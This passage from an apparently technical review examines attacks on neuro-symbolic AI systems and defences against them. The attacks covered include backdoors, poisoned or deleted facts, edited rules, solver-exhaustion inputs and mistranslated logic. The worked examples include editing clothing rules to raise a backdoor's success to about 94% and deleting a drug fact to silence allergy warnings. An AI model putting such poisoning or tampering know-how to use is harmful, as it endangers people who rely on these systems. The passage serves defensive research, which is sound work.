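When the detector and the program run on separate machines, an attacker can target the messages between them. Suppose a car's camera unit sends the message "no pedestrian" to a central computer. Anyone who can alter that message doesn't need to fool the network. Readable concepts make this attack easier, because a purely neural system split across two machines might instead send hundreds of unnamed numbers, which would be harder to change for a particular purpose.

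Human correction can also give attackers a way in. When a person corrects a digit in the addition program, the sum changes at once. A false correction changes it just as easily, and an attacker needs only an ordinary reviewer's access to make one. If developers also use the corrections for training, the false ones become poisoned concept labels. Mättas and colleagues list human revision as a recurring type of interface, so it should have the same protection as any other input.

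The way a system converts scores into symbols also affects its robustness. DeepProbLog passes probabilities to the program, but a simpler design might report a pedestrian only if the score is at least 0.5. A change from 0.51 to 0.49 then turns "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian", and the program can't distinguish 0.49 from 0.01. If it received the probability, it could follow a more cautious rule, such as stopping whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 0.05. An ordinary classifier also has a cut-off at its final answer, but a system with 21 yes-or-no concepts has 21 of them, and an attacker may need to cross only one.

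### Altered rules and poisoned facts

Rules and facts are the clearest new entry points. To use them, an attacker needs either permission to edit them or influence over a source from which the system imports them.

The clothing task shows how much a small edit could matter. The original rules let the "T-shirt" backdoor through for 5,527 of the 9,294 test inputs. Now suppose the attacker can also edit the facts about T-shirts. The test inputs listed by Corallo and colleagues are enough to calculate how many the altered rules would let through:

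| Facts about the T-shirt | Inputs that allow "T-shirt" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,527 | 59.5% |
| Suits every season | at least 6,343 | at least 68.2% |
| Suits every season and has its own position on the body | 8,733 | 94.0% |

With both changes, the rules block the backdoor only when the second item is also a T-shirt. Since the backdoor almost always succeeded when the rules allowed it, the combined attack would probably work about 94% of the time. This figure is calculated rather than measured, because Corallo and colleagues did not let their attacker edit the rules. The edit would be easy to overlook in ordinary use, since the new rules would still allow every answer that the old rules allowed.

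Tampering with trusted context is less powerful than tampering with rules, but it can still remove most of the protection. Corallo and colleagues excluded this attack because an attacker who controls both the picture and the context has a trivial task. The table shows the difference on the arithmetic tasks. It gives the largest share of inputs that an attacker could turn into each target, assuming that all trusted digits are equally common and the attacker always forces the same digit.

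| What the attacker controls | Sum of 13 | Product of 24 | Product of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The picture and the trusted digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The picture, the trusted digit and the rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dommari's example rule, about an account that sends data from an unusual location, has the same weakness because it stops helping if the attacker can write to the server log.

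Deleting a fact may be harder to notice than adding a false one, because a false fact appears in the trace of each conclusion that uses it, while a conclusion that is never reached leaves no trace to inspect. Prolog and the languages built on it, including ProbLog, treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. Suppose a hospital's program warns doctors when a patient is allergic to a family of drugs and the prescribed drug belongs to that family. If someone deletes the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the program no longer warns doctors who prescribe amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy.

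An attacker can also change a conclusion by altering a fact that seems unrelated to it. In the earlier ProbLog example, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off the alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, and when it does, the chance of a burglary is 0.1 / 0.28, or about 36%. If an attacker raises the earthquake's probability to 0.9, the alarm sounds with probability 0.91 and the chance of a burglary falls to 0.1 / 0.91, or about 11%, even though the rule and the fact about burglaries are unchanged. A reviewer may find a wrong number like this much harder to spot than a wrong rule.

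In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A single false fact that contradicts the others can therefore make all conclusions worthless, and a reasoner that detects the contradiction may return no answer. An attacker who only wants to stop the system could use either effect. Some systems can tolerate contradictions, so this weakness depends on the kind of logic they use.

Many systems use a changing set of facts. Banerjee and colleagues point out that developers constantly add new information to the databases that language models use, and that correct answers depend on the integrity of those databases. False entries may do more damage in a logic program than in a language model. A language model might ignore a false passage or detect that another passage contradicts it, but a logic program will apply a false fact in every case that matches its rules.

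*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes a design for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. It identifies poisoned logs and compromised feeds of threat information as ways to attack the system, and puts a symbolic filter in front of a language model that has its own neural safeguards. The paper claims that the filter intercepts such attacks "deterministically", but it also plans for well-formed malicious entries that get past the filter, and describes purely structural filters as "blind to semantic manipulations". A deterministic filter treats the same entry the same way every time, but it can still miss harmful entries. The paper supports its design by matching it to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. This can show which attacks the designers considered, but it doesn't measure how many the system would stop.

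### Solvers that run out of time

A solver's running time can differ enormously between two problems of the same length, whereas an image network usually does about the same amount of calculation for every picture of a given size. Marra and colleagues name the amount of computation needed for symbolic inference and learning as one of the field's two major challenges, and Mättas and colleagues list extra computation among its recurring trade-offs. Both are describing ordinary use, but an attacker could choose problems that take the solver a long time.

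A short problem can be very hard for a solver. Suppose 11 simultaneous meetings each need their own room, but there are only ten rooms. A person can see at once that this is impossible. Written in basic logic, the problem has 110 statements of the form "this meeting is in this room" and 561 constraints, of which 11 require each meeting to have a room and 550 prevent two meetings from sharing one. Many solvers rely on a method called resolution, which combines two constraints to derive a third. On problems of this type, the number of resolution steps needed grows exponentially with the number of rooms. The difficulty also depends on the solver, because one that can count rooms and meetings avoids it.

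The access an attacker needs to slow the system down depends on which inputs determine the size of the problem. When DeepProbLog adds digits, the rules and the query determine the size of its diagram. Altering the pixels changes the probabilities in the diagram but not its size, so an attacker would have to submit more images to slow the system down.

The risk is greater when the network decides how many facts the program receives. RUNE, which searches satellite images, lists the objects in each picture before it looks for something like "six planes aligned". There are 210 ways to choose six planes from ten, but 3,838,380 ways to choose six from 40. If a program checked every group, an attacker who made the detector report 30 extra planes would multiply the work by more than 18,000, so a perception error could become a running-time problem. A well-written program would rule out most groups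 early, and Scallop's limit on the number of proofs may reduce the work further. This example doesn't show that RUNE has this weakness.

When a language model writes the solver's formulas, anyone who can ask it a question may be able to cause a slow search, so an attacker could overload the solver with only remote access. The solver is a new target for an existing kind of attack, since *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* warns that purely neural checks are also susceptible to resource exhaustion.

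Developers can set a time limit for the solver, but what the system does when time runs out is just as important. An attacker who can make the solver too slow can interrupt the service if the system refuses to answer, or bypass the rules if it falls back on the network's unchecked answer. A car might need to slow down when its solver does not respond, while a credit system could pass the case to a person.

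### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

An attacker needs very little access to interfere with translation into logic, because the language model translates text from users or documents. By the test above, this text is an old entry point, since a purely neural chatbot reads it too. The new danger comes in the next step, when the solver reasons from a mistaken translation and its conclusion appears to be proven.

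Suppose a company's travel policy allows business class if a flight lasts more than eight hours and a director approves. The language model translates this as

business class ← long flight *or* approval

when the policy requires

business class ← long flight *and* approval

An employee with a director's approval then asks about a six-hour flight. The solver proves that business class is allowed, and every step of the proof is valid, although the policy forbids it. The two formulas give the same answer when both conditions hold and when neither does, so a tester who tried only those cases would miss the mistake. Checking that the formula is well formed would not reveal it either, because both versions are well formed.

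Mättas and colleagues list "artifact-validity risk" among the trade-offs. An artifact here is a machine-readable object such as a query, a plan or a proof. They also warn about the word "grounding", which developers of language-model systems use for links to documents and tools. Such links do not by themselves guarantee that a symbol has the right meaning or that an answer is correct. In the travel example, the system could cite the right page of the policy next to the wrong formula.

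Translation errors accumulate over a long document as misread digits do over a long sum. If a model translates 99% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it has only a 61% chance of translating a 50-sentence policy without a mistake. Most questions depend on only a few sentences, but an attacker can look for a mistranslated sentence and ask about it.

An attacker might also cause a mistake by changing the wording of a question. Mättas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which small changes to school mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of language models, even though the problems remained logically equivalent. The survey gives these results as evidence about purely neural systems, so they are only indirect evidence about translation, and newer models may be less sensitive. Still, they suggest that developers should test several wordings of the same question and check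 that the resulting formulas agree.

### Explanations that support the attacker

An attacker who makes the network misread a concept also corrupts the explanation, without needing any extra access. In the untargeted tests by Corallo and colleagues, the BadNet attack turned most of DeepProbLog's correct sums into wrong ones that still obeyed the addition rule. A trace of any of these answers would show correct arithmetic on a misread digit.

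In driving, a successful attack has to produce a plausible explanation, because the output must satisfy the rules. To make the car drive through a red light, an attacker must make the network report a reason to go and no reason to stop. The trace might then read "green light, therefore forward". BadNet almost always achieved "forward", so the weakness in the output has been measured. Corallo and colleagues did not study people, so the results don't establish whether a convincing trace makes the error harder for a driver or an auditor to notice.

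Strict rules also remove a useful warning sign. When a backdoor makes the neural model answer 13, an impossible product, a check for impossible answers would catch every case. DeepProbLog never gives an impossible product, so the same check catches none of its errors. Blocking an impossible answer is still better than detecting it, but someone who monitors only for broken rules will see no violations during an attack that makes nearly every answer wrong.

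### Signing, reviewing and repairing the rules

Advocates can reply that explicit knowledge is easier to protect than a neural network. A developer can digitally sign a file of rules so the system can check that nobody has changed it since an authorised person approved it. A version history records each change and lets the developer restore an earlier file. People can also review a proposed rule before it takes effect and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

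Signatures and version histories work for any file, including one that stores network parameters. The advantage of rules is that people can understand the changes. In the clothing program, a reviewer would see that somebody had changed the season of a T-shirt to "any". Retraining a network may change millions of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. The reply therefore deals very well with tampering when the program is short and has a trusted team of editors.

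It works less well for a large collection of facts. If 1,000 facts change each day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes nearly 17 hours. The organisation will probably check only a sample, while an attacker may need to get just one false fact through. A signature can confirm which supplier sent the facts but not that they are true, and an attacker who has taken over the supplier's system may be able to sign false ones. Checking a file when the program starts also doesn't protect the copy in memory from the kind of bit flips that Banerjee and colleagues describe.

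*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) applies cryptographic controls to AI-driven business workflows. Such controls are valuable when the main danger is an unauthorised action, but they help less if the AI misreads an invoice and requests a payment it is authorised to make.

Reviewing translations works best when the text rarely changes. A company could translate its travel policy once, have an expert check the formulas, and sign them. Most of the translation problem then becomes one of protecting fixed rules, which is easier, although the system still has to translate each employee's question. If a language model rewrites the formulas every time, nobody can review them in advance.

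The reply only partly helps with the other weaknesses. A reviewer may spot a rule that could make the solver very slow, but signing that rule doesn't speed up the solver. An investigator can use a version history to find out which rules were in force when a car drove through a red light, but the history doesn't help anyone decide whether the light was really green.

One benefit of a knowledge base is that it can be repaired quickly. Scaraggi and colleagues argue that small updates to it can reduce how often a system needs retraining and how much new data it needs. However, an attacker's small malicious update can also take effect without retraining. Repair is also much harder if the tampering happened before or during training, because the network learns its concepts through the rules.

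Suppose a system learns to add pairs of handwritten digits from 1 to 9, but someone has changed its rule from A + B to A + B + 2. The labels on the sums are correct, so the network can fit them all only by reading every digit as one lower than it is. It reads a 3 and a 4 as a 2 and a 3, and the altered rule returns 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The system could score 100% on a test of its answers. If a reviewer later removes the extra 2, the system returns 5 for the same pair of images, and every other sum is also two too low until somebody retrains the network.

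## Defences and formal guarantees

Signing a program's rules does not stop someone from altering a picture. To defend against altered pictures, a developer can train the network to resist attacks and then test it, or try to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. A system that passes a test has resisted only the attacks tried, and a better attack may still succeed. A proof covers every change within its limit, but only if its assumptions hold.

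Chiatti and colleagues place systems on a similar scale of assurances. At one end are networks trained without stated requirements, which someone has to check from outside. In the middle are networks that learn under soft constraints or have a layer that gives forbidden outputs zero probability. At the other end are networks whose structure guarantees that they meet the requirement. A system's place on the scale depends on the requirement, since obeying the rules and staying accurate under attack are separate requirements.

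### Traffic signs and rules about their attributes

The usual defence against altered pictures is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) adds rules to this procedure. It uses a German collection of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes and gives each class a fixed list of attributes. A stop sign, for example, is red and octagonal, has a white border and belongs to the priority category. The network turns each photograph into 512 numbers, from which one branch predicts the class and others predict attributes such as shape and colour.

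Two terms added to the loss bring the rules into training. One rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all classes with the same attributes. If eight speed limit signs share their attributes, each has a target probability of 1/8, so confusing two speed limits adds less to the loss than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign.

The other addition compares the network's confidence in a class with its confidence in that class's attributes. In simplified form:

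T = (product of the attribute probabilities) / (probability of the class), but never more than 1

penalty = −log T

If the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, "red" 0.95 and "octagonal" 0.9, then T is (0.95 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.95 and the penalty is about 0.05. If an attack lowers "octagonal" to 0.2 without changing the class, T falls to about 0.21 and the penalty rises to about 1.56. Because all the branches share the same 512 numbers, reducing this penalty also changes the features that the network uses to predict the class.

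As with other training penalties, the rules no longer constrain the answer after training, so only tests can show how robust the network is.

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues tested the network with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. FGSM makes the whole change in one step and is usually easier to resist than PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

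| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 98.67 | 36.70 | 25.50 |
| Ordinary images, with rules | 97.90 | 38.30 | 19.90 |
| FGSM images | 96.50 | 45.00 | 35.00 |
| FGSM and ordinary images | 96.40 | 46.70 | 34.10 |
| FGSM and ordinary images, with rules | 98.20 | 63.10 | 42.68 |
| PGD images | 4.50 | 43.60 | 38.65 |
| PGD and ordinary images | 7.00 | 44.30 | 39.70 |
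| PGD and ordinary images, with rules | 98.50 | 65.75 | 56.00 |

The paper's headline gains of 18.1% and 17.35% over adversarial training are percentage points. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 63.1% under FGSM and from 38.65% to 56.0% under PGD. However, the adversarial training baselines were trained only on attacked images, whereas the models with rules were also trained on ordinary ones. Over baselines trained on both, the gains are 16.4 and 16.3 points.

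The PGD comparison has a more serious problem. The model without rules, trained on PGD and ordinary images, got only 7% of unaltered signs right but 39.7% of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a worst-case attack can never raise accuracy. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong attacks during training distorted how the model represents ordinary images. But the model with rules was also trained on PGD images and got 98.5% of unaltered signs right. The rules may have stabilised the training, or the baseline may have been badly set up. Either way, the gap doesn't show how much rules add to a defence that already works.

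The models trained with FGSM allow a fairer comparison, because all of them classified more than 96% of unaltered signs correctly. Under PGD, the stronger attack, adding rules raised their accuracy from 34.10% to 42.68%, a useful gain of about 8.6 points but only half the headline figure. Without adversarial training, the rules lowered accuracy under PGD from 25.5% to 19.9%. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues accept that symbolic logic alone is not enough.

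They report no attack adapted to the rules. An adapted attacker might try to make the model read a 30 speed limit sign as an 80, since the two signs have the same shape and colours. The overall accuracy figures don't show how often the model made such mistakes. If a developer used the attributes as an alarm, for example by flagging any "stop sign" that was not octagonal, an adapted attacker would try to change the class and the attributes together. Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. A version of the model trained with FGSM at a limit of 0.5 reached 74% accuracy under FGSM but only 25% under PGD.

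It is also unclear whether the content of the rules caused the gain. The attribute branches give the network more to learn from every picture, which could make its features more stable whatever the attributes mean. Assigning shapes and colours to the classes at random would test this. If the network trained that way became just as robust, knowledge about traffic signs would not explain the gain.

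### Wrong labels in event detection

*DeepProbCEP* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2023) had earlier claimed robustness in "adversarial settings", but against a different threat, in which the adversary could only put wrong labels in the training data and did not alter any images or plant a trigger. It used DeepProbLog to detect complex events, which are patterns of simpler events in a stream of data. For example, a system listening to a street might report a worrying event when a siren follows the sound of children playing. In the main tests, the simple events were handwritten digits, and a complex event occurred when the latest digit had already appeared within a short window.

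Roig Vilamala and colleagues changed up to 100% of the labels, in steps of 20 percentage points. The system performed well until nearly all the labels were wrong when they chose the wrong labels at random, but accuracy fell quickly when they consistently relabelled each event as one particular other event.

Suppose 80% of the labels for one event are wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other events, each gets about 8.9% of the labels, and the right label is still the most common at 20%. If the wrong labels are all for the same event, they outnumber the right ones four to one, and the network learns the wrong answer.

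In another test, Roig Vilamala and colleagues relabelled only one type of event. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but at high noise levels the system identified almost none of that event's real occurrences. If the event were a gunshot, the system could look accurate and still miss most gunshots. Roig Vilamala and colleagues therefore recommend checking each class separately.

DeepProbCEP was much more accurate than purely neural models on small training sets. But only DeepProbCEP was tested with wrong labels, so those results don't show whether its rules made it more resistant to them than a neural model.

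### Proving that an answer cannot change

Attackers can send gradients backwards through a compiled logic program, and Manginas and colleagues use the same structure to carry guarantees forwards. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each pixel with a range that covers every permitted change. If the limit ε is 0.001, a pixel with brightness 0.5 becomes the range from 0.499 to 0.501.
2. Carry these ranges through each layer of the network to get a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every concept.
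3. Carry the bounds through the program. If the lower bound for the right answer is above the upper bound for every other answer, no permitted change can alter the result.

In a small digit-addition example, the first image is either a 3 or a 5, and the second is either a 4 or a 2. The probability of a 3 is a, and the probability of a 4 is b. If the method has established after the second step that a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.8 and 0.95, then the probability of a 5 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and that of a 2 between 0.05 and 0.2.

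The sum 7 comes from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, so

P(7) = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b)

With every factor at its lowest value, P(7) is at least 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.565. With every factor at its highest value, P(9) is at most 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and P(5) is at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The answer therefore remains 7 for every image within the limit.

This quick method is too cautious. It uses a = 0.7 in the first part of the formula and a = 0.9 in the second, although a can have only one value at a time. The exact minimum and maximum of such a formula always occur at corners, where each probability is at one end of its range:

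| a | b | P(7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The exact minimum is 0.62, not 0.565. The difference matters more when the ranges are wider. If a could fall to 0.55 and b to 0.7, the quick method would give 7 a lower bound of 0.39 and 9 an upper bound of about 0.43, so it could not prove the answer safe. Checking the corners shows that P(7) never falls below 0.52, so the answer is safe. The quick method can therefore fail to find a proof even when no attack exists.

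### The cost of a proof

Two probabilities have four corners, and n probabilities have 2ⁿ. For five digits with ten possible values each, an exact method might have to check 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion. Manginas and colleagues prove that computing exact bounds directly from the rules is NP^#P-hard. NP refers to the search through the corners, and #P to the work at each corner, which involves adding up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy the rules. Compiling the rules once makes the work at each corner quick, but the search remains. According to *Best Paper at NeSy 2025* (2025), a note by one of the researchers, they also show that a yes-or-no version of the problem is NP^PP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class.

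Manginas and colleagues tested sums of two to six digits with three values of ε, and allowed 72 hours for each of the 15 experiments. The quick method finished all of them on a single processor thread. A slower method used the same bounds for the network but calculated exact bounds for the program, with up to 1,024 threads. With ε = 0.01, it verified no sums of five or six digits in the time allowed. Marabou, an exact verification tool, needed an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit classifier alone.

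The quick method was almost as precise as the slower one. With ε = 0.001, it guaranteed as many two-digit sums and only 1.6 percentage points fewer five-digit sums. The classifier was 98% accurate on single digits, so it would get about 90% of five-digit sums right if its errors were independent. The quick method could guarantee only about 77%. The difference includes sums that an attack could change and safe sums that the method could not prove safe.

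They also applied the quick method to real dashcam images. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required braking for a red light or a car in front, and prohibited braking and accelerating at once. Each check took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Images with a guarantee (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
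| 0.00005 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

These changes are very small. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 each level is about 0.004 from the next. No guarantee remained when each pixel could change by a quarter of a level, whereas the attacks on NeuroShield could change each pixel by eight levels. The method is fast enough for realistic images, but on these networks it doesn't yet cover changes large enough to matter in practice.

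Manginas and colleagues suggest training networks to be easier to verify. Another option is to change the network's structure. *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that use simple logic gates instead of multiplication, which suits symbolic proof methods better. This is a reasonable sense of robustness "by design", as long as someone still carries out the proof for each trained network.

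### What the proof leaves out

The dashcam guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns whether the two networks' outputs satisfy the rules. The program calculates the probability of this as

P = (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

and a frame passes if P stays above 0.5. Now imagine an attack that makes the first network almost miss a red light, with a probability of 0.05, and makes the second choose "accelerate" with probability 0.95. If there is no car in front, P = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 0.95. The frame passes, and the car drives through the red light. The proof shows that the two networks agree with each other under the rules, but not that either is right.

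A proof also takes the rules and the meanings of the concepts as given. If someone has changed the rule A + B to A + B + 2, a verifier can still prove that small changes to the images will not alter the answer, even if the answer is wrong. It can also prove this for a network that consistently reads pedestrians as red lights.

A proof also does not cover changes beyond its stated limit, such as fog or a backdoor patch. A developer would need a separate proof for each threat, with a suitable description of the permitted changes.

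Even the software that prepares the proof can contain errors. *XLOG* (2026) describes an engine that checks whether a compiled program matches the formula it came from. It searches for a case in which the formula is true and the compiled version is false, and then for the reverse. If neither exists, the two are equivalent. This catches mistakes in the final stage of compilation, but not in the earlier steps that turn the original program into a formula, or in rules that were wrong from the start.

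### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a statistical guarantee that is much easier to obtain. The system returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. To build these sets, the developer keeps some labelled examples out of training as a calibration set. Each example gets a score that is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th-smallest score as a cut-off. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

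*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to concepts and final answers together. Its method, COCOCO, builds separate sets for concepts and answers, then uses the rules to remove members that don't fit. If the possible digits are {3, 5} and {4, 2} and the possible sums are {7, 8, 9}, it removes 8, because no available pair adds up to it. It also removes the pair 3 and 2, because 5 is not among the possible sums.

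Removing members from the sets can remove the true concepts or the right answer. If the concept sets miss the true concepts at most 10% of the time, and the answer sets miss the right answer at most 10% of the time, each revised set contains the truth at least 80% of the time. This bound assumes that the rules are correct and complete. In one image collection, the rules did not distinguish dogs from horses or automobiles from trucks, which lowered the guarantee for the final answer to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%. The measured coverage was higher, at 89%.

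The sets can make a system's uncertainty much clearer. On chest X-rays, DeepProbLog identified the whole combination of symptoms correctly only 47% of the time. COCOCO returned 2.9 combinations on average, and the true one was among them 83% of the time. A doctor could also use a variant of the method to limit the number of options. With at most two answers and five combinations of symptoms, the variant covered the right answer in 91% of cases and the right combination in 89%.

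The results are less useful for MNIST-EvenOdd, the digit task prone to reasoning shortcuts. Trained without concept labels, DeepProbLog classified both digits correctly only 13% of the time. An earlier conformal method, which revised only the set of sums, had to list all 100 pairs of digits. COCOCO reduced this to about 12 pairs and covered the true one 90% of the time. Since the original list excluded nothing, the reduction came from the predicted sums and the addition rule, not from what the network had learned about individual digits. COCOCO also needs some concept labels for calibration, even if the network was trained without any.

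The main limitation for security is that the guarantee assumes the calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, as if all came from one shuffled pile. An attacker who alters only the new inputs breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If attackers altered 1% of the pictures and every resulting set missed the right answer, 90% coverage on the rest would still give 89.1% overall. Conformal sets therefore express ordinary uncertainty well, but they are not a defence against attack.

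### What a robustness claim should report

A claim that a neuro-symbolic system is robust should give enough detail for readers to judge what it covers:

- The attacker. State which images, labels, trusted inputs and rules the attacker can read or change, and by how much. Test several limits.
- A matched neural baseline. Give it the same data, training and image network, and check that it works on ordinary inputs. A baseline that gets 7% of unaltered traffic signs right doesn't meet this condition.
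- Accuracy before and during the attack, as well as the success rate and its definition.
- Attacks adapted to the rules. Try to cause wrong answers that the rules allow, attack the concept predictions directly, and let the attacker choose a trigger after seeing the trusted inputs.
- Concept accuracy, with and without an attack. Report it for each concept, since an average can hide one that the network never detects.
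- The integrity of the rules. State who can edit the rules and facts, how the system detects unauthorised changes, and what happens if a false fact gets through.

A claim based on a proof should state the exact property proved and the largest change the proof covers. A claim based on conformal prediction sets should explain why the calibration data resemble the inputs the system will receive.

The digit-counting test by Richards and colleagues comes fairly close to this standard because it used a white-box attacker and a neural baseline that was almost equally accurate before the attack. A full report would also include how many individual digits the network still read correctly, how the models performed at larger limits, and who could edit the counting rule.
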